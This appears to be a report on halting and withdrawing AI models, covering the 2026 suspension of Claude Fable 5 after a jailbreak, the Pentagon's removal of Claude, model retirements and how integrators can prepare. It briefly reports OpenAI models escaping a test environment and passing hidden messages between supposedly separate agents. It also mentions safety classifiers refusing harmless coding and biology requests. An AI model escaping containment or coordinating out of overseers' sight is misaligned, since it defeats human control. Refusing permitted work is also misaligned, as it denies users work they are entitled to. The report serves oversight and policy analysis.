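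Programmers usually add a model's code to the main copy of a program by *merging* it. Their tools can reverse a merge, but the programmers need to know which changes the model wrote. The longer they wait, the more new code may depend on those changes. If the model's code has a security flaw, attackers may already have used it, so the programmers have to look for intruders as well as remove the flaw. A company that labels model-written changes as they arrive has a list of them to start from.

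Nobody can reliably call back an email or a public post once people have read it, and a correction may reach fewer of them. A short delay before an agent's messages go out lets operators stop the unsent ones when they halt the agent. Most companies keep backups of their records, but restoring last night's backup to undo an agent's changes also erases everything that employees entered this morning. A log that records the old value beside each change lets staff reverse the agent's changes one by one. They still have to find out whether anyone shipped goods or refused a loan because of a wrong entry.

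Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself do damage. If the airline's assistant is moving a traveller to another flight and the model goes down after the old seat is cancelled but before the new one is booked, the traveller has neither. Software can avoid this by treating both steps as one transaction and cancelling nothing until the new booking succeeds. For longer tasks, the control software can record each finished step so that a person or a fallback model can take over. An ordinary halt might let agents reach a safe stopping point first, but that is a bad idea when the agent itself is the danger.

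Agents can also leave things behind that other agents use. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their isolated test environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the models wrote files to an internal OpenAI service for software components and used it to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate. Stopping a model does not delete such files, and another agent could read them later. Access keys, new accounts and scheduled tasks can persist in the same way.

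Preventing such effects is easier than cleaning them up. OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex, its programming assistant, to run a check that sends potentially dangerous operations back to the user. A developer or customer can require human approval before any payment, deletion or outside message, and let the agent do reversible work alone. Each agent can also have its own access keys, which staff can cancel in the same operation that stops the model.

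## The 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

The fullest public test of a halt so far began on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models from all customers within hours of a government order. It restored them in steps over the next three weeks. Customers could reach both models only through servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, so there were no downloaded copies. The case therefore shows how a halt works under favourable conditions.

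### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, which helps organisations find and repair weaknesses in their software. Fable 5 was the public version. Its classifiers blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic set them to block many that were probably harmless too.

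Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, tested Fable 5 that week and found a *jailbreak*, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else, and officials asked him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials.

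Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company said the government called at 1pm, gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, and provided no details of the threat. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official complains that the company described its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The two sides would have had less to dispute if they had agreed on an emergency contact before the release and logged the calls.

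Anthropic received the written directive at 5:21pm. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension on its status page at 8:50pm, according to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10pm.

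| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon tells senior officials about the jailbreak |
| Friday 12 June, 5:21pm | The directive reaches Anthropic |
| Friday 12 June, about 10pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| Friday 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
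| Tuesday 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Fable 5 had been public for about 80 hours when it was suspended, fewer than five of them after the directive. As with OpenAI's over-flattering update, people spent far longer finding the problem and deciding what to do than switching off the model. An order backed by penalties took the model offline before midnight on Friday, after an informal request earlier that day had achieved nothing.

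### Why a partial order became a total halt

Lutnick's letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, and according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, it did not order a general shutdown. But US export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a *deemed export*. To comply, Anthropic had to know each user's nationality as well as location.

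A developer can usually estimate a customer's location from an internet address or a payment card, and Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries. But neither an address nor a card shows citizenship, so a location filter would block an American on holiday in Paris and admit a French engineer living in Chicago.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. Even a fairly accurate check would have left the company legally exposed. If 100 million people used a model, 40 million of them were foreign nationals, and a hastily built check wrongly admitted 1% of that group, the developer would still be serving 400,000 people illegally.

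Officials may not have minded the full halt, since the company says they had asked for a complete withdrawal that afternoon. A regulator who wants only a partial halt has to define it by something the developer already records, such as named organisations, types of account or categories of request. Otherwise the developer must either build a new identity check first or halt everything. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Applying such controls to hundreds of millions of accounts would mean collecting a great many identity documents in case a similar order came again.

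### What other companies' customers saw

Anthropic needed Amazon's help to cut off customers of Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service. Amazon notified them that night that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. The notice appears in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

GitHub (2026) disabled Fable 5 throughout its programming assistant, Copilot, on the day the suspension began. It had been releasing the model gradually, and business customers could use it only if their administrators switched it on, so fewer people had to switch models than if Fable 5 had been the default.

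At GitLab, a competitor, the model became unavailable before the product was ready. Users who picked Fable 5 in its chat tool got an error message, according to GitLab's incident record, *Duo* (2026). Error rates stayed high until engineers removed the model from the service, and users then had to choose another one by hand. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, moved its customers' custom agents to Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still on sale, as Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) shows, so the agents kept working but on a model their owners had not chosen.

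IsDown (2026) lists raised error rates on Opus 4.8 a little over an hour after Anthropic announced the suspension. Traffic displaced from Fable 5 may explain them, but Anthropic gave no cause in that listing, and Opus 4.8 had similar trouble on later days.

The suspension did little harm to these companies because they all already offered other Claude models they could switch to. Fable 5 was also just three days old, so few customers could have built anything that depended on it.

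### The return, in steps

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had stalled by the next day. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when he allowed Mythos 5 back for more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

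The exemption covered a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). That solved the nationality problem, because Anthropic only had to know which organisation a user belonged to. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The more dangerous version of the model returned while the safer Fable 5, whose users nobody could list, stayed off, which makes sense if the government cared most about who was using the model.

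Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says it stops the technique used there more than 99% of the time. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks these commitments.

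Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services on 1 July and was to return to the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a test that day in which the model worked through one Bedrock route, a second route returned errors, and a third responded as if the model did not exist. A cloud company has to reopen and test each route, and customers may find some working before others. Notion closed its incident that evening, 18 days and 19 hours after opening it.

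Claude Fable 5 was more restricted after the suspension than before it. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to Opus 4.8. Refusals were already frequent before the suspension, and AWS's *Model card Anthropic Claude Fable 5* warned customers that the rate was "materially higher" than for earlier Claude models. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained after the return that the model was refusing basic biology questions and restricting coding tasks. Anthropic promised to reduce the mistakes but published no rate for them in its announcement, so it is unclear how often the classifier flags harmless requests.

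The company also gave up staff time and some independence. It offered the government dedicated research teams, substantial computing power, and earlier access to new models and their safeguards. It is setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. Some of these commitments build on cooperation that predates the order, so the suspension was not the only reason for them.

### Measuring what programmers lost

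The suspension also gave researchers a rare chance to study a model that users lost and regained on dates they did not choose. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used it to measure how much Fable 5 had helped programmers. People who pick the newest model may be more skilled or may give it harder tasks, so comparing the users of two models is usually weak evidence about the models themselves. The suspension made it possible to compare the same people with and without access.

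Hua collected *pull requests* from GitHub. These are proposed changes to a program's code, which somebody then merges or rejects. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can add a line naming the model that helped, so Hua could see which model people were using. The study followed 297 developers who had named Fable 5 in a pull request during its first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5.

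The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other over the same dates. If Fable 5 users' merge rate fell by three percentage points in some period while the control group's fell by one, the method attributes two points to the loss of the model. Hua estimated the equation

$$Y_{it}=\alpha_i+\gamma_t+\beta_0P0_{it}+\beta_1P1_{it}+\beta_3P3_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

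Here $Y_{it}$ is 1 if a pull request that developer $i$ opened on day $t$ was merged within seven days, and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between developers, $\gamma_t$ for anything that affected all developers on a given day, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ for chance. The three $P$ terms mark the Fable 5 users' pull requests before the release, during the first three days, and after the return, so each $\beta$ compares that period with the suspension. Hua's main estimate is $(\beta_1+\beta_3)/2$, the average advantage of the two periods when Fable 5 was available.

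| Fable 5 users | First three days | Suspension | After the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pull requests naming Fable 5 | 82.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% |

These shares are also an outside check on the halt, since anyone could have found them in public records. The remaining 0.9% does not mean that some people kept access, because a few late mentions of the model may come from pull requests containing code from earlier sessions. Most of the work moved to Opus 4.8, which appeared in 74.6% of the group's pull requests during the suspension.

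The merge rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Access to the better model might therefore have led to anywhere from one fewer to four more merges per 100 pull requests. The Fable 5 users opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, including those that didn't name a model.

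As a check, Hua compared the weeks before the release with the suspension, two periods when nobody had Fable 5, and found a difference of −2.6 points, which chance could explain. Most other ways of weighting the data also gave small, uncertain gains. The exception, which counted all the developers' pull requests and weighted each developer equally, gave a gain of 3.6 points (interval 0.1 to 7.1). Prolific developers dominate the main estimate, so a typical developer may have lost a little more than it suggests.

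A separate comparison of five ordinary Claude upgrades also found no gain. The merge rate of developers who switched to the newer model changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Because these developers chose when to switch, the comparison is weaker evidence about cause, but its narrower interval makes a large effect on merging less likely.

Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming skill, against 69.2% for the older Opus 4.8. Hua suspects that losing the much better model mattered so little because developers mostly give models tasks that Opus 4.8 could already do. Fable 5's safeguards may also have narrowed the gap. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, another programming test, one in five of Fable 5's runs switched to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal, and Fable 5 led by only 1.6 points.

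For a regulator, this is encouraging evidence that a developer can withdraw one model with little measured loss while a close substitute stays available. But a merge is a weak measure of good work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own author and 90% had no approval from any other account, so a merge shows that the author considered the job finished. More than nine in ten pull requests were merged within a week, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. The study also can't show how much time Fable 5 saved.

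The sample was also narrow, since only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. Some developers may have moved work to other companies' tools during the suspension. Hua left out the first weekend because code from before the shutdown might have distorted the results. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it excludes the days when error messages and hurried switching would have caused the most disruption.

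The low figure after Fable 5 returned is hard to interpret. Anthropic had released another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June, and until 7 July subscribers could use Fable 5 for at most half of their weekly allowance. The new classifier may also have discouraged some users. The study cannot separate these explanations from the possibility that users had found Opus 4.8 good enough.

This evidence does not show what would happen if a government halted a whole class of models. If the order had also covered Opus 4.8 and its rivals, the developers would have had to use much weaker models or work without AI. Hua cites research that found no change in the overall output of experienced developers in Italy during its ChatGPT ban, but that ban removed only one company's product. The study also does not separate out the Mythos 5 partners, whose tool had no equal in its speciality. More than 100 security researchers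 complained that the suspension was hampering legitimate defensive work, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

### Was the order justified?

The government cited national security. Officials believed that the jailbreak gave the public access to dangerous hacking skills that Anthropic had called too risky to release, and that the company had dismissed the problem. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of asking for cooperation, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

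Officials were also worried about Mythos 5, which Anthropic had been offering to a growing list of organisations. Herrera and Nolan describe a dispute over the list, which included a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. News accounts suggested it was SK Telecom, which denied any such link. These suspicions would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, even though no one outside the list could use it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China might try to copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The order could block access to future answers but could not prevent the use of any already collected.

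Anthropic later backed up its claim that other public models could find the same flaws by testing several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. These are the company's own results, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, also told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents. She said defenders need AI to do this kind of work.

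If Anthropic's results are right, the public still had every ability described in Amazon's report during the halt. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on Friday night could have found the same flaws with Opus 4.8 on Saturday morning. The halt most hurt people who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for tasks the substitutes did less well, many of them defenders.

The government's best reply is that it was judging what the jailbreak might lead to as well as what Amazon had already found. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a broader jailbreak could have given the public abilities that no rival offered. Officials told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos, and Fox Business reports that they believed the testers had already unlocked its full cyber abilities. Anthropic denies this and says that outside testers had found no *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a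 wide range of dangerous behaviour. It adds that researchers at the government's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who tested the safeguards before and after the repair, found them extraordinarily strong.

On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about the jailbreak. A pause of a few days would still have been defensible, because officials had to act before anyone had checked the report thoroughly. Keeping Fable 5 off for 18 days is harder to justify, because the government could quickly have tested Anthropic's claim about other models. Anthropic might also have avoided the order by temporarily blocking the reported behaviour during the checks. That would have annoyed some users, but the new classifier does too.

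Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* collects several criticisms of the administration and Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, was baffled that it would loosen controls on chips for China while cutting off allies who were using Mythos to protect critical systems. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed the order on Amodei's "fear mongering." The policy analyst Adam Thierer agreed that Anthropic had invited such controls but considered the order a serious escalation in political control over AI.

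The same essay points out a contradiction between the order and a memorandum the administration had issued a week earlier. The memorandum was meant to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which US forces depend, yet the order made Anthropic cut off allied governments that relied on Mythos. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that depends on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Foreign customers who agree may choose open-weight models instead, which would make future halts less effective.

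Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but it objected to the procedure. It wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. When Anthropic shut the models down, the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan quote a legal researcher who doubted that the export rules applied. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass defended the speed of the response, telling Semafor that officials had worked diligently for two weeks to protect security while keeping America ahead in AI. His defence does not address the lack of a published test for imposing or lifting the order.

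Anthropic has since proposed a way to grade jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The first score depends partly on how the halted model compares with its substitutes, and by Anthropic's account Amazon's finding would rate low on it. Anthropic promises immediate countermeasures for the most severe class, but its outline sets no score at which a government should order or lift a halt.

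## Removing a model from other companies' products

Fable 5 was too new in June 2026 for other companies to have built much around it. A model that has been part of another company's product for a year is much harder to replace. The model's developer can still refuse that company's requests within minutes, but by then the company has written its product's code, instructions and tests for that model.

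### How a product comes to depend on one model

When the airline's server sends a traveller's question to a developer, the request includes the name of the model that should answer it. Developers usually give each version a dated name, and often a shorter one. Anthropic, for example, accepts requests for Claude Opus 4.5 with or without the date at the end of its name. Other names, such as OpenAI's "chatgpt-image-latest", point to whichever version is current, so a product that uses one can move to a new model without anyone at the integrator deciding to switch. Greenberg Traurig considered the June order especially important for companies whose products adopt the latest model automatically.

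The airline's engineers also write a prompt that tells the model how to address travellers, when to offer a refund and how to format a booking change so that other software can read it. They adjust the wording until this model behaves well, then test it on past conversations. Some integrators also *fine-tune* the model, which means training their own version on their own examples. If the airline uses an agent, the model calls the booking system itself, and each step depends on the one before.

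The airline may buy access to the model from a cloud company instead of the developer, or through a *gateway*, a service that passes requests to many developers' models under a single account. Its suppliers may also use the model in software they sell to the airline.

Once a Claude model retires, requests to it return an error, and each product handles the error as its programmers planned. If they planned nothing, a feature such as a help window breaks. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers of its automation software that workflows using two old Claude models would fail when they next ran. A workflow that runs once a quarter could break months after the model retired, when its users may have forgotten the change.

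Fine-tuned versions are harder to replace. OpenAI shuts them down along with the model they came from, and from 6 January 2027 it will stop even active existing customers from training new ones through its self-service platform. An integrator that loses a fine-tuned model after that date will have to reproduce its behaviour with a prompt or use the same training examples to fine-tune another provider's model.

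Gateways can hide a halt by sending traffic to another model without the traveller or the airline noticing. A model that has disappeared from a menu may also still be running. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells models, removes a retiring model from its control panel a week before shutting it down but keeps answering API requests for it until then.

### Why a replacement is not a drop-in

Changing only the model's name in the code may break the product. Many older programs set a *temperature*, a number that controls how much a model varies its wording. Claude 4.7 and later models reject requests that set it to anything but the default. If a company moved from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.8, the replacement Anthropic recommended, its requests would have failed if they still set a low temperature.

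A replacement that accepts the request may still behave differently. It may interpret the airline's refund rules more strictly, or add a friendly sentence where the booking software expects only a date. Its safeguards may also differ. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude instead of the one for government users, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

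Small differences in accuracy matter most for agents, because errors accumulate. If a rebooking takes 20 steps and the old model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes about 98 rebookings in 100. A replacement that is right 99% of the time looks almost as good in a test of single steps, but it completes only about 82.

Some integrators also need permission to switch models. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check customer commitments, data-handling rules, validation procedures and sector regulations before they send work to a different model. A hospital that validated its software with one model may have to repeat the validation, even if the new model is very good.

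### Retirement and a same-day halt

Developers routinely withdraw old models and give customers time to prepare. The notice period varies by seller. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, publishes its own withdrawal dates.

| Seller | Notice before a model stops | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Publicly released models on platforms that Anthropic operates; Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own dates |
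| OpenAI, generally available models | At least 6 months | Shorter if safety or compliance requires it |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | At least 3 months | Same exception |
| OpenAI, previews | Sometimes about 2 weeks | Same exception |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | Resold models |
| Microsoft | Varies by model | Some have a retirement date but no earlier stage that closes them to new customers |

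Notice periods have become shorter in practice. Anthropic gave users of Claude 2 about six months in 2025, but it has allowed only 60 to 62 days for every retirement date it has set since December 2025. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. This gave users three months instead of six, and OpenAI gives no reason in its list.

The same model can also be withdrawn from different services on different dates. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn (2026), GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and was due to leave standard Azure deployments on 31 March. Two versions remain on OpenAI's own API until January. The customer who asked the question feared that his product would go down.

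A same-day halt produces the same error message as a retirement but is harder for customers to manage. During a retirement's notice period, engineers can send the same requests to the old model and its replacement and compare the results. After a halt, they can't do this unless they saved the old model's outputs. A retiring model also usually has a newer and better successor, whereas a halt may remove the newest model and leave customers with an older one, as the June order did.

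Retirement also does not necessarily end all use of a model, which a halt must do. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. A regulator who accepts a retirement in place of a halt should ask whether any customer has such an arrangement.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In the Pentagon dispute, the customer had to remove the model. When the ban came in February 2026, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the department's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The department mainly used Claude to sift and summarise intelligence reports, including for the war on Iran. Officials knew Claude would be hard to replace, and one told Axios that rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens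 to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave the Pentagon six months (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). The Pentagon therefore kept depending on a supplier it had just called a security risk. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

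The six-month deadline slipped by about a month because new memos restarted the count. Breaking Defense found that Hegseth's announcement implied a deadline of 27 August, a memo of 6 March moved it to 2 September, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April moved it to 29 September. The Air Force didn't issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. When the Air Force Research Laboratory formally notified its contractors on 9 July, 98 of the 180 days allowed by the April memo had passed. An order passed down a hierarchy needs a deadline for each level as well as a final one.

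Small companies moved faster, and ten defence start-ups backed by the investor J2 Ventures began replacing Claude in their defence work within days, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Hegseth had first barred contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but the government later limited the ban to work on defence contracts. This made the task easier, because a contractor could keep Claude for its civilian customers.

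Only the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions, and applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Citing the BBC, 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the department still finished late because Claude was in several of its systems.

Under Secretary Emil Michael says the switch has gone well. He told Vincent that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. Michael had championed the ban, so his account needs independent support. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But this official attributed the difference to the lack of API access and agents on those systems, so the comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models.

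Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supply during a war.

On 27 August Judge Lin, in the California court, ruled the other designation unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond the statute. On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation it was reviewing. The majority found "ample support" for the risk label, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that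 the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

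Anthropic's win in California did not restore the use of Claude. Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, and the second designation remained in force. Two weeks after her ruling, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved. A removal that takes months is expensive to reverse, so a customer that has finished one has little reason to undo it when a court finds the order unlawful. The best time to challenge such an order is therefore before the removal begins.

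### A safety switch or a threat

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, the White House turned the Pentagon's complaint into a general rule. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. They can grant waivers of up to a year, and must update their procurement so they can quickly adopt models from several vendors.

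The memorandum leaves unclear whether a company may keep an off switch to use with the government's consent. The phrase about government "knowledge and approval" directly follows the ban on modifying a system and may apply only to modification. If so, a company would be barred from having an off switch at all. The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies the approval requirement to disabling as well, which would allow such a switch.

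A developer's ability to shut off its model can both protect people and endanger them. Suppose a developer learns that attackers can make its model reveal the documents it is summarising. It would normally refuse all requests until it had fixed the flaw. An officer in the middle of an operation would then lose the model because of a decision by a company outside the chain of command. The officer may prefer a model that leaks documents to no model, and the developer cannot see enough of the operation to judge whether that is right.

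Anthropic had no such switch for the Pentagon's copies of Claude. The California court found that the company could not see how the department used the model, and that its ban on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons was only a contract term. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. It also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining reason for treating Anthropic differently was distrust of the company.

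The appeals court majority nevertheless accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The two findings are compatible because a developer that cannot reach a delivered copy still trains the next model, and could teach it to refuse certain tasks without telling the customer. Lawfare reports that the government feared undisclosed guardrails of this kind.

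But every developer has this influence, including the companies that replaced Anthropic. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a public backlash, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The risk is therefore a better reason to test each new version and keep several suppliers than to remove one. Michael himself called the department's reliance on a single model a mistake.

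The strongest reply is about the contract more than the technology. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates uncertainty for the military whenever it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. Dario Amodei answered that Anthropic's exceptions covered broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military (quoted in Fortune, 2026). That may be true of those two exceptions, but a commander still has to know in advance which uses fall inside them.

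A clause like the one in NSPM-11 moves the power to halt a model from the developer to the customer. A halt can still work if the contract names an official who can stop the model at any hour and requires the developer to report dangerous faults to that official immediately. Without such an official, a rule meant to stop a company from switching off a military system could leave nobody able to switch it off quickly.

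### Chinese models inside American products

Open-weight models present the opposite problem, because their developers cannot cut off integrators. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work.

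The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

The forecast of "years" is plausible for a whole economy, though it comes from politicians who want action now, and a single company could probably replace a model much sooner. When a hosted model stops, every product that depends on it produces an error, which helps to find those products. A downloaded model keeps working after a ban, so nobody has to look for it until an auditor asks. The Pentagon needed seven months to remove a hosted company's products from its own systems and contracts, even though it could cancel the contracts of suppliers that refused. A ban on Chinese weights would have to reach companies with no government contracts, including some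 that do not know which model their suppliers use.

### What an integrator can do

An integrator can prepare for a halt whether or not it agrees with the reasons for one. *Total Recall*, the research firm Forrester's analysis of the June suspension, recommends testing fallback models in advance and using software that can reroute requests between providers. A second model from the same developer is enough if only one model stops. But an order can cover the whole company, as the Pentagon's did, so important products need a fallback from another developer.

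Before switching models, OpenAI suggests running representative requests through the old and new ones and comparing answers, speed and cost. The integrator should save the results, since the old model may not be available later. It also has to repeat the tests regularly, because the recommended replacement can change. In its notice about the June 2026 retirements, Make told customers to replace Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic now recommends Sonnet 5.5, which behaves differently.

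The airline next needs a record of every place where its products call a model. Anthropic lets customers download their usage by model and API key. If each product has its own key, the file shows which products would fail, rather than only that something would. The record should include agents, workflows that run rarely, and model names that point to the latest version. It should also cover suppliers' software, and Forrester advises asking each supplier for a list of the AI models in its products.

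Running a model on its own machines also protects an integrator, and Forrester recommends exploring this as a way to avoid outside control. The advice is sensible for the integrator, but each company that follows it moves some of its use out of reach of a regulator trying to halt the model. A fallback model hosted by another developer gives much of the same protection without putting more copies into circulation.

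Contracts should then say how fast each party must act. An airline could require its help-desk supplier to stop all calls to a halted model within an hour, restore the service on a tested fallback within a day, and remove the old model's names and keys from its code within a month. The supplier should also have to announce any change of model. Greenberg Traurig warns that a supplier might otherwise keep sending requests to a suspended model, and advises companies to record when access ended and which substitute took over. The one-hour deadline is realistic only if the supplier has practised, so the contract should require a yearly trial in which the supplier switches the model off and reports how long that took.

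## When users depend on the model

Preparation like the airline's protects a company better than it protects the people who use a model every day. If enough of them would suffer without the model, whoever can order a halt may decide against it or later reverse it, even though the developer could carry it out in minutes.

People depend on a model for work when they need its output to finish their tasks. They depend on it for skill when they have stopped practising, or never learned, what it does for them, and for companionship when they value their conversations with that particular model. When a model is halted, another can often replace its output the same day, but it can't restore a lost skill, and someone who misses the halted model as a friend may not want another one.

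### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed the option to switch back. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

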